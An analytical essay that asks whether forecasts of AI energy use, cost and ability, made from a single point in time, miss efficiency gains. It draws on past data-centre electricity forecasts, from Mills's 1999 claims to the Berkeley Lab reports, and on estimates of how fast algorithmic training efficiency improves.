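# Do AI forecasts made from a single point in time miss efficiency gains? Short-term and lasting trends in generative AI

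## What a snapshot forecast holds fixed

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or computer code. Forecasts of its cost, electricity use and abilities often start from a single measurement, such as the energy used to produce one answer or the score on one test. The forecaster holds that measurement fixed and assumes that something else will grow, usually the number of users. Critics object that the technology becomes more efficient so quickly that the measurement is out of date well before the date being forecast. Whether they are right depends on which quantities change, how fast and for how long.

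### Training, inference and tokens

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns to predict text during this stage, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

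Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference grows with every question users ask. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, puts inference at 60 to 70 per cent of AI's electricity use in 2024.

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is about as long as a short word, but it can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a commission of the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which breaks into "un", "believe" and "able". AI companies often charge by the token, and processing more tokens takes more computing and electricity.

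Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithmic efficiency is higher when less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance on the same hardware. Better methods and better chips both make AI cheaper, but only better methods raise algorithmic efficiency.

A reasoning model has learned to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The steps use additional tokens, so each answer costs more. Many frontier models, the most capable at a given date, now work this way.

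### Level, rate and change of rate

A snapshot forecast takes the value of a quantity at one date and holds it fixed while other things grow. Around the start of 2024, the data-centre energy researcher Mytton described an example in *Expect more overestimates of AI energy consumption*. It divides OpenAI's energy use at the time by its 100 million users, then multiplies the result by a billion users. This assumes that energy per user stays the same as the number of users grows.

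*Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a set of course notes, defines a zeroth-order forecast as one that assumes tomorrow will look like today, and a first-order forecast as one that extends a line through recent data. Mytton's method is first-order for users and zeroth-order for energy. The result can depend on which trend the forecaster extends. The notes give the example of late February 2020, when extending the trend in Covid cases pointed to trouble, while extending the trend in free intensive-care beds would have suggested that little was about to change.

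A quantity's level, its rate of change, and any change in that rate are easy to confuse. The level is the quantity's value on a given date. Estimating the rate of change requires values from several dates. Forecasters call this estimate a trend and usually express it as a factor per year.

Suppose the energy an AI model uses per answer starts at 8 units and halves every year. The next yearly reading is 4, as expected, but the one after it is 1 instead of 2. Engineers may have found a single improvement worth an extra halving. That would be a one-off gain, which shifts the level once and leaves the later rate unchanged, so the next reading would be 0.5. Or there may have been a trend break, a date after which the rate is clearly different. If energy now falls fourfold a year, the next reading would be 0.25. Up to the third reading, the two cases look the same. A snapshot forecast assumes the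 energy stays at 1 in every later year, which is too high in both cases.

Forecasts of AI ability have the same problem. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who assumed in 2024 that the best score would stay fixed would have missed all of the later gain, and one who extended the old trend would have missed more than half of it.

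Forecasts that extend a trend can also be wrong. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) gives the example of planners in Washington State who set out to build five nuclear plants because electricity demand was rising. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke that trend, and the builders completed only one plant. Some households in the region are still paying for the other four.

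### The arithmetic of totals

One identity underlies most forecasts of what AI in use will cost or consume:

total = number of tasks × tokens per task × cost (or energy) per token

The equation holds by definition, so a forecast built on it can be wrong only if its inputs are wrong. If the number of tasks grows by a factor of *n*, the tokens per task grow by a factor of *k*, and the cost per token falls by a factor of *e*, the total changes by a factor of *n* × *k* / *e*.

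A snapshot forecaster who correctly predicts growth in the number of tasks and holds everything else fixed predicts a change by a factor of *n*. The forecast is then off by a factor of *e* / *k*. It is too high if the cost per token falls faster than tasks lengthen, and too low if tasks lengthen faster. Because the forecast already accounts for growth in use, the error does not depend on *n*.

In an invented example, a service gives a billion answers a day, each 300 tokens long, and uses 0.001 watt-hours (Wh) per token. That makes 0.3 Wh per answer and about 110 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. Use of the service then grows tenfold.

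| Invented case | Answers per day | Tokens per answer | Wh per token | GWh per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 billion | 300 | 0.001 | 110 |
| Snapshot forecast | 10 billion | 300 | 0.001 | 1,100 |
| Energy per token falls fivefold | 10 billion | 300 | 0.0002 | 220 |
| Answers also become five times longer | 10 billion | 1,500 | 0.0002 | 1,100 |

If energy per token falls fivefold, the total only doubles, and the snapshot forecast is five times too high. If answers also become five times longer, the two errors cancel and the snapshot is right, so Mytton is a little too strong in saying of extrapolations like this that "they are always wrong". If answers become ten times longer instead, the total is 2,200 GWh, twice the snapshot forecast.

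All this assumes that the starting level is correct, but it is often wrong. The identity needs the mean energy of a task, whereas published figures tend to describe a typical one. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated requests to frontier models. The median request used 0.297 Wh, close to what Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have published, but the mean was 0.797 Wh because a small share of heavy requests used most of the energy. Counting users' visible prompts also undercounts tasks, since AI agents (programs that carry out a job in many steps) make further calls to the model on their own. For present-day use at an Australian university, multiplying the typical figure by the number of visible prompts gave a total that was too low by a factor of about 3.4. These modelled numbers depend on an assumed mix of tasks,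 but the mean would still differ from the median under most other mixes.

If a forecast relies on an inflated estimate of current energy use, it will also start too high, regardless of how efficiency changes later. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), estimates from small or poorly optimised installations overstate the energy used for inference by a factor of 4 to 20.

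### The critique as an argument

The case against snapshot forecasts of totals rests on four premises:

1. The forecast holds efficiency fixed.
2. Efficiency is improving fast.
3. It will go on improving over the forecast's horizon.
4. Growth in use and heavier tasks will not cancel the gain.

If all four are true, the forecast total is too high.

The first premise is older than generative AI. In 2021 the energy researchers Eric Masanet and Jonathan Koomey published a commentary on estimates of the internet's electricity use. According to UC Santa Barbara's summary, *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls*, one of their points was that models that underestimate efficiency gains in data centres often overestimate growth in the centres' energy use. Koomey (2021) wrote in *Our new article published today in Joule* that growth in data traffic does not necessarily imply growth in energy use, because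 the outcome depends on how fast efficiency improves.

One has to read a forecast to check whether it has this fault. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, writes that a year earlier many public estimates still multiplied the energy of a query by the growth in users. Mytton now relies on three sources, which use equipment shipments, construction projects and models of the energy system. The first premise, as it stands, is false of forecasts like these. A critic would have to show that their assumptions about efficiency are too cautious, which takes much more work.

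Few people dispute the second premise. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, with very wide error bars. Using less compute for training does not by itself reduce the energy needed for each answer, so only the IEA's figure bears directly on the identity above.

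The third premise is a prediction, and opinions on it differ more. In Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption*, de Vries and others argue that AI will outgrow any further gains in hardware efficiency. They see hardware as reaching the limits of Moore's law, the long-running shrinkage of chip features. Their argument covers only hardware, while *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* attributes the largest expected gains to smaller models, designs that suit inference, and software that sends easy questions to models that use less energy.

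Mytton's position on this point has shifted. In the earlier essay, Mytton expected AI's energy use to plateau eventually, even as usage grew massively, because the incentive to cut costs is strong. The 2026 essay still cites that incentive but adds that the biggest source of efficiency gains in the 2010s has already been used. Companies made those gains by moving their work out of inefficient server rooms into large modern facilities. The major AI developers started out in such facilities, so they cannot make the move again. The move was effectively a one-off gain spread over a decade, and anyone who treated it as a trend would now expect too much further improvement.

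I think the fourth premise carries the most weight, and it contains two separate claims.

It assumes that the number of tokens per task will grow more slowly than the efficiency of producing each token, and that use will not grow beyond what the forecaster allowed for.

Evidence on heavier tasks complicates the critics' case. According to the IEA, video generation, reasoning and agentic work can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. If one simple query in a hundred were replaced by a task that used a thousand times as much energy, the average query would use about eleven times as much, which would cancel out a tenfold gain in efficiency.

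The other claim depends on rebound, the extra use caused by a fall in unit cost. Suppose energy and price per token both fall tenfold. Total energy then halves if people use five times as many tokens, and doubles if they use twenty times as many. *Photons = Tokens* argues for the larger response, with each tenfold fall in cost expanding the market more than tenfold. Its example is the surge in demand after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. We cannot tell from one episode how much of the surge was due to the price and how much to growth already under way, so the size of the rebound remains uncertain.

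The critics could still be right even though totals are rising. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes efficiency gains without precedent in energy history and still projects that data-centre consumption will double by 2030. In the invented example, the total doubled and the snapshot forecast was still five times too high.

### Cheaper or more capable

Forecasts of ability invite the same objection with the sign reversed. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the reasoning in a small model. An investment of *i* dollars buys a quantity of compute that depends on the hardware, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn that compute into performance:

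performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers can train a better model on the same budget.

In another invented case, a developer has $100 million to spend on training when efficiency improves tenfold. It can spend $10 million on a model that would have cost $100 million with the old methods, spend the full $100 million on one that would have cost $1 billion, or choose something in between.

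The access effect shows up in the fixed-ability price, the lowest price for a given benchmark score on a given date. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The performance effect shows up in measures such as the ECI, or the time horizon that the evaluation group METR tracks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

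A snapshot forecast of ability assumes that models will not later do what they cannot do today. If efficiency keeps improving and developers use at least part of the gain to improve performance, the forecast underestimates what models will be able to do. There are exceptions where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues mention programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. Further efficiency gains on that task can do little except lower the cost.

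A developer who uses a tenfold efficiency improvement entirely to raise performance still spends as much as before. A critic therefore cannot apply the full tenfold to both versions of the critique, that forecasts of cost are too high and that forecasts of ability are too low. Different developers can choose differently. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, smaller developers gain access to abilities that used to be out of their reach, while the largest investors continue to reach new abilities first. Reasoning models show the trade-off within a single answer, because they gain ability by using more tokens, which increases the middle term of the identity.

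## Earlier forecasts of data-centre electricity and why they missed

Analysts were forecasting the electricity use of computers long before generative AI, and enough time has passed to check those forecasts. The best documented are for data centres, the rooms and buildings that house servers (computers that run software and store data for other machines) along with their power supplies and cooling. This record can be used to test whether forecasters hold efficiency fixed.

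### Half the grid within a decade

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet used 8 per cent of US electricity, and that computing as a whole, including the manufacture of chips and computers, used about 13 per cent. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade. Amory Lovins, an energy analyst at the Rocky Mountain Institute, challenged the numbers. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the emails that followed.

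Huber and Mills knew that efficiency was improving, but they argued that demand would grow even faster. They pointed out that Cisco's newest router carried 16 times as much data as its predecessor on the same power. They also expected chips, in a decade or so, to hold 67 times as many transistors while drawing about twice the power.

One of their figures still relied on energy use at a single point in time. They wrote that a billion PCs online would need as much electricity as the entire United States could then supply. Their estimate for 1999 works out at about 2,900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year for each device on the internet. At that rate, a billion devices would use 2,900 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kWh), or about four-fifths of US consumption at the time. So the claim holds only if energy use per machine stays at its 1999 level or rises.

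Lovins expected efficiency gains to outpace growth in demand, citing 15-watt servers, flat screens and low-voltage chips. Lovins also suspected a more basic fault, because most of Mills's figures for current electricity use were several times higher than any published data.

In December 1999, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) checked those figures line by line in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*. They replaced Mills's assumptions with measurements where they had them. Their estimate of the total was 36 TWh a year, about an eighth of Mills's 295 TWh.

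| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Koomey and colleagues (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts (kW) each, instead of 250 |
| Servers for other web sites | 52 | 2.1 | Several sites share one server |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Energy per minute of calls, instead of 500 kW per exchange |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each, instead of 1,000 |
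| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts each, and fewer hours online |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | At most 0.3 kW each, instead of 1 kW |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per PC, a fifth of Mills's figure |

The mainframe figure was the largest error. Mills assumed that each machine drew 125 kW and needed another 125 kW for cooling. Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kW. The IBM mainframe that Mills cited as typical had a maximum rating of 6.4 kW. Koomey and colleagues halved that rating to estimate the machine's actual draw, quadrupled the result to allow for attached equipment, and added 50% for cooling.

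Mills made a simpler error when he counted 70 per cent of a reported 5 million web sites as separate servers, although one server can host dozens of sites.

Some of the corrections are rough too. The figure for telephone exchanges is based on information from a contact at one phone company, and nobody had good data on how much office computing was "for the internet". But Koomey and colleagues often chose assumptions that favoured Mills when they were unsure. For example, they considered their figure of 200 watts for a PC an overestimate and their manufacturing figure an upper bound.

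The memo dealt only with current use, not the growth forecast. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) addressed both. It estimated that office, telecoms and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3 per cent of US electricity, compared with Mills's 13 per cent. It also reported that US electricity sales had grown by 2.1 per cent a year since 1995, while the internet was spreading, down from 2.6 per cent a year in the previous decade. Many other things affect electricity sales, and Koomey accepted that proof from national totals would take several more years of data.

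The inflated starting level accounts for a fourfold exaggeration, apart from any error about efficiency. Growth from 13 per cent to 50 per cent is a factor of 3.8, and the same growth from 3 per cent would have reached only about 12 per cent. It is harder to say how much of the remaining error came from ignoring efficiency. US data centres used about 1.8 per cent of the country's electricity in 2014, but that figure leaves out the desktop computers and telephone exchanges that Mills counted.

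The most famous overestimate in the field is a weak example of the first premise, because it included a long discussion of efficiency and its largest demonstrable error was in measuring electricity use at the time.

### Eight flat years

The forecasts of the 2010s fit the premise better. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, distinguish bottom-up estimates from extrapolations. A bottom-up model counts the equipment in use, multiplies the count by the power each device draws, and adds the energy for cooling. This takes a lot of data, so bottom-up studies are rare. Between them, other analysts extrapolate by scaling up an old bottom-up total in line with internet traffic or spending on data centres.

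Several well-known extrapolations suggested that the world's data centres had doubled their energy use since 2010. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, note that some also predicted it would triple or quadruple over the next decade.

Masanet and colleagues made a new bottom-up count and found that global data-centre electricity use rose by about 6 per cent between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh. Over the same period, the number of applications running on the world's servers rose more than sixfold, internet traffic more than tenfold, and storage capacity 25-fold. Energy per application must therefore have fallen by about a fifth every year.

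One cause was virtualisation, software that lets several applications share a server as if each had its own. It saves energy because a lightly used server still draws much of its maximum power. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016) estimated that the average US server ran at 14 per cent of its capacity in 2010, and that an idle server drew 59 per cent of its maximum power. If power rises linearly with workload, as they assumed, a server at 14 per cent of capacity draws about 65 per cent of its maximum power, and four of them together draw 259 per cent of one server's maximum. Moving all the work to one server and switching off the other three raises that server's workload to 56 per cent and its power to 82 per cent, which cuts total power by about two-thirds.

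Companies also moved their computing from their own premises to hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that cloud companies run. Servers there are busier, so the same work takes fewer of them.

The large sites also use less energy for cooling. Engineers measure overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that the average PUE in 2014 was 2.5 for a server room inside an ordinary building and 1.2 for a hyperscale site. At those averages, moving a server from the server room to the hyperscale site cuts total energy by 52 per cent, with no change to the machine or its work.

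Servers also did more computing for the same electricity and drew less power when idle, and storage drives held far more data. Koomey (2020) reports that between 2010 and 2018, energy per computation fell by a factor of four, the number of servers per application fell by a factor of five, and average PUE fell by a quarter.

These gains overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. A server that computes faster can host more applications, for instance, and so improves two of the measures. Changes in the number of servers per application and in PUE can explain most of the saving. With a fifth as many servers and three-quarters of the PUE, each application would use 15 per cent as much energy as before if power per server stayed the same. The actual figure was about 17 per cent. This rough calculation ignores storage and networks, but it shows that much of the saving came from running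 more applications on each server.

Global data-centre electricity use remains in dispute. *How much energy do data centers use?*, a blog post by a co-author of a review of 258 published estimates, names only two research groups with credible global models, and gives their figures for 2020 as 196 TWh and 400 TWh. With a gap that wide, growth since 2010 could have been well above 6 per cent, though it would still have been far below the growth in computing.

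### Four pitfalls

In their 2021 commentary, Koomey and Masanet traced mistaken forecasts to four pitfalls, including oversimplifying, for instance by leaving out part of the improvement in data centres, and treating data traffic as a measure of energy use. UC Santa Barbara reports that Masanet compares a network to a train. Most of the energy moves the train itself, so doubling the number of passengers does not double the energy used.

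Overgeneralising means assuming that a whole system grows as fast as one part of it. Many cloud companies used far more energy at the end of the 2010s than at the beginning, but traditional data centres used less as work moved to the cloud. An analyst who measured only the cloud would have forecast a boom in total energy use that did not happen.

The remaining pitfall is projecting early growth too far ahead, which even a forecaster who has allowed for efficiency can do. Koomey cites the late-1990s prediction that information technology would use half of US electricity. Masanet doubts that any projection in this field stays accurate beyond a few years. This is partly because new uses appear. The two researchers noted that few people five years earlier could have predicted how much computing would go into mining bitcoin. Masanet admitted, "We've encountered these pitfalls in our own work."

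### A plateau that ended

Berkeley Lab's 2016 report, which Koomey and Masanet co-wrote, is now the best example of the opposite error. In it, Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014. Use had grown by nearly 90 per cent from 2000 to 2005, by 24 per cent from 2005 to 2010, and by only 4 per cent from 2010 to 2014. In their main scenario, current trends continued and use reached 73 TWh in 2020.

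The team projected how the number of servers, their utilisation, their power draw and the overhead at each kind of site would change over time. They also modelled a scenario in which the industry's energy-saving efforts stopped in 2010. In that scenario, chips still become faster and more efficient per computation, but server utilisation, idle power and PUE stay at 2010 levels. Data centres then use about 197 TWh in 2020, 170 per cent more than in the main scenario. Over the decade, the difference adds up to 620 TWh, more than eight times what the country's data centres used in 2014.

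Eight years later, many of the same researchers checked the projection in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They found that use stayed at about 60 TWh a year until 2016, then rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of US electricity. Growth averaged about 7 per cent a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18 per cent a year from 2018 to 2023. The trend changed in 2016, so the 7 per cent figure averages two flat years and two years of growth at about 12 or 13 per cent.

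From 2018 to 2020, data centres used more electricity than the 2016 report projected in its main scenario or in any of the five alternatives it offered as possible futures. All five alternatives assumed extra efficiency, which would have cut use in 2020 by up to 45 per cent, and none assumed faster growth in demand. The only scenario higher than actual use was one with efficiency efforts frozen in 2010, which was never meant as a forecast.

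The forecast of 73 TWh for 2020 and the actual 76 TWh in 2018 are not directly comparable because they are on different bases. The researchers also revised their estimate for 2014 from 70 TWh down to 58, the figure that Berkeley Lab (2025) gives. Part of the revision came from a small error in how they had projected a trend. In 2016 they had extrapolated the rising power draw of the largest servers over many years at a constant percentage rate, and got wattages higher than those of any such server they have since seen on the market.

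Scaling the old projections down in proportion to the new 2014 figure gives a fairer comparison. For 2020, the main scenario, which projected the efficiency trend, becomes about 60 TWh, and the frozen scenario, which assumed no further efficiency efforts, becomes about 163 TWh. Actual use in 2020 must have been between the 76 TWh of 2018 and about 106 TWh, the level that two years of 18 per cent annual growth would give. The main scenario was therefore too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, and the frozen scenario too high by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. Projecting the efficiency trend was about as inaccurate as ignoring it, even though the frozen scenario started four years earlier and had more time to diverge from actual use.

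Extending the flat line past 2020 would have produced a larger error, with an estimate for 2023 that was too low by a factor of nearly three. Shehabi and colleagues stopped at 2020 and warned that their main sources of efficiency had limits, which the industry might soon reach. They wrote that the stability they had found might prove to be "simply a plateau" before growth resumed.

They attributed the miss to the rise of AI, which their scenarios had not captured. Their figures support this only in part. Servers with AI chips used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023, but conventional servers' use also roughly doubled, from about 30 TWh to nearly 60. AI servers can explain little of the earliest growth, unless their small consumption in 2017 multiplied within a year. The total number of servers also began to rise in 2017. A forecast that predicted AI's growth perfectly but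 held everything else flat would still have been well below actual use in 2023.

Efficiency kept improving after the plateau ended, but demand grew faster. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that the national average PUE fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, and that each generation of computing hardware did more work per unit of energy. They estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, up 14 per cent in a year, although they have revised their figures for earlier years down slightly. Total use had been flat in the early 2010s because rapid efficiency gains offset rapid growth in demand, so a change in either trend was enough to end the plateau.

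According to the 2020 worldwide study, as reported by Data Center Dynamics, enough potential for efficiency gains remained to absorb the next doubling of computing with a negligible rise in energy use. At the pace of the previous eight years, a doubling would take about three years. The claim was about what was technically possible, so the later growth in the United States does not refute it. In the same year, Masanet and Lei warned of a significant risk that demand, particularly from AI, would begin to outpace efficiency.

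Mills now draws a stronger conclusion. *Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (Mills, 2025) told Congress that data centres use more power because of efficiency gains. He said a single smartphone as inefficient as a 1984 computer would use more electricity than a whole congressional building, so nobody would own one without those gains. This is the most extreme form of the rebound argument, in which extra use outweighs the entire saving.

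It may describe computing over forty years, but it fits the 2010s poorly. Even if cheaper computing caused all of the sixfold growth in applications between 2010 and 2018, that growth roughly offset the efficiency savings. Efficiency alone therefore can't explain why electricity use was nearly flat in one period and rose by 18 per cent a year in the next.

### The move that AI companies cannot repeat

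Part of the reason is that companies had largely finished moving out of inefficient server rooms. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that the share of US server energy used in companies' own data centres fell from more than 60 per cent in 2014 to nearly 10 per cent in 2023. By then, hyperscale sites and colocation sites (shared buildings where companies rent space for their servers) accounted for almost 80 per cent.

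AI companies started out in efficient sites, as Mytton observed, so they have little overhead left to remove. Smith and colleagues put the average PUE of sites that house AI equipment at 1.145 in 2024. Removing all overhead, including cooling and power-supply losses, would save those sites less than 13 per cent of their electricity. That is a quarter of what a company saved by moving a server from a typical server room to a hyperscale site in 2014. Smith and colleagues expect the average to fall only to 1.136 by 2030, which would save less than 1 per cent.

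Server utilisation, the other source of efficiency gains in the 2010s, has more room left to improve. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers used for training run at 80 per cent of capacity, so filling them completely would yield at most a quarter more work. They assume that inference servers will reach only 20 per cent utilisation by 2030, because operators must install enough of them for the busiest hours, and that an idle AI server draws 20 per cent of its rated power. If a working server draws 60 to 80 per cent, the range in the 2024 report, an inference server at that utilisation uses at least half of its electricity while idle.

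The idle figure comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The utilisation figures come largely from conversations with industry experts, and Smith and colleagues found little measured data to check them against. If the utilisation figures are roughly right, operators could still save a good deal of electricity by sharing servers between inference and work that can wait until demand is low. That saving is also limited, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

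## How fast AI training becomes more efficient

Nobody knows the least compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so training efficiency has no obvious limit, unlike a data centre's overhead or utilisation. Most researchers who have measured training efficiency find that it improves quickly, as the critics' second premise requires. They disagree about how quickly and, since late 2025, about why. The cause matters for forecasts because gains from a few old methods that work better at larger scale would stop if training runs stopped growing, while gains from a steady supply of new methods could continue.

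### Reading a gain off two curves

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new training method reduces the compute needed for the same performance. If the new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, the gain is 3.

To measure an efficiency gain, researchers train a series of models, from small to large, with the old method and plot each model's loss against the compute used to train it. Once they subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove, the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. They then do the same with the new method. The gain at any chosen loss is the compute the old method needs to reach that loss, divided by the compute the new method needs.

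In an invented example, the old method needs 9 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 3 × 10¹⁸, so the gain is 3. At a lower loss, the old method needs 9 × 10²¹. If the curves are parallel, the new method needs 3 × 10²¹ and the gain is still 3. If the new curve is steeper, the new method might need only 3 × 10²⁰, a gain of 30. Researchers call a gain scale-dependent if it changes with the size of the training run.

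### The estimates

Some researchers report how long the compute requirement takes to halve, and others report a factor per year. A halving time of *h* months converts as follows:

yearly factor = 2^(12/*h*), so 8.4 months gives 2^(12/8.4) = 2^1.43 ≈ 2.7

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement in image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they found that training a model to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. They suggested that in a slowdown, efficiency might double only every five years, a factor of about 1.15 a year.

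For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss *L* from its number of weights *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assume that each weight and each token counts for more every year, which has the same effect as increasing *N* and *D*. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the growth rates that best fit the 231 results also show how quickly the compute needed to reach a given loss fell. It halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

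At that rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. No comparison in the data shows a gain that large, and the researchers warned against relying on this extrapolation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with ability. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, the method behind the ECI, and assumed that a model's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training compute:

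score = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimated slope averaged 0.168 across families of models that Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

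That figure is uncertain because *k* is estimated from only three families of four models each. Calculated separately, the yearly factors for the families are 5, 4 and 20.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four published estimates and got about 2.5 a year. Half the weight is on the falling price of inference, so this figure doesn't measure training efficiency alone. The three training estimates in the pool average about 1.9 a year, and one of them deliberately leaves out all scale-dependent gains.

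| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy of a 2012 image classifier | 1.7 | not given here |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard text collections | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score on combined benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Tadepalli | Mixed, half of it inference | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

These differences compound, so over five years a factor of 1.7 a year becomes 14, a factor of 2.7 becomes about 140, and a factor of 6 becomes nearly 8,000. A forecast that assumed fixed training efficiency would be badly wrong in all three cases, but one that extended the wrong trend could be just as far off.

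In an Epoch AI newsletter, Ho described a weakness that the language-model estimates share. The 2024 study assumes that all companies are equally good at training at any given date, but they are not. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but Ho's best guess is still that efficiency grows about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

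### Two changes whose value grows with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding the positions of words raised efficiency by a factor of 1.44. Better normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, raised it by 1.87, and a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, raised it by 1.67. The gains also overlapped. If they had multiplied, reverting four components at once would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by only 1.33.

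The largest change in the period was the move from recurrent networks to Transformers. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares the tokens in a passage directly with one another. At small scale, the modern Transformer had a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network. Adding published estimates for other improvements, including better data, raised the total gain to about 76-fold. The figure of 22,000 is roughly 290 times that total.

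Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's curve was steeper. Its gain rose from 7.9 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower one. The removable part of the loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.067 for the LSTM and compute^−0.089 for an early-style Transformer. Setting the two losses equal shows how the gain grows:

LSTM compute ∝ (Transformer compute)^(0.089/0.067) = (Transformer compute)^1.33

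gain = LSTM compute / Transformer compute ∝ (Transformer compute)^0.33

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage, even if nobody improves the Transformer.

The other scale-dependent change was a better balance between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, finding that model size and data should each grow about 3.2-fold. The old advice made little difference to small training runs, but in large ones it produced models much too big for their data.

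Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the scale of 2023 training runs. They estimate a 352-fold gain from moving from LSTMs to Transformers (under the old advice on balance), 3.7-fold from correcting the balance, and 2.6-fold from everything else they included. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap to 22,000 is only 6.5-fold.

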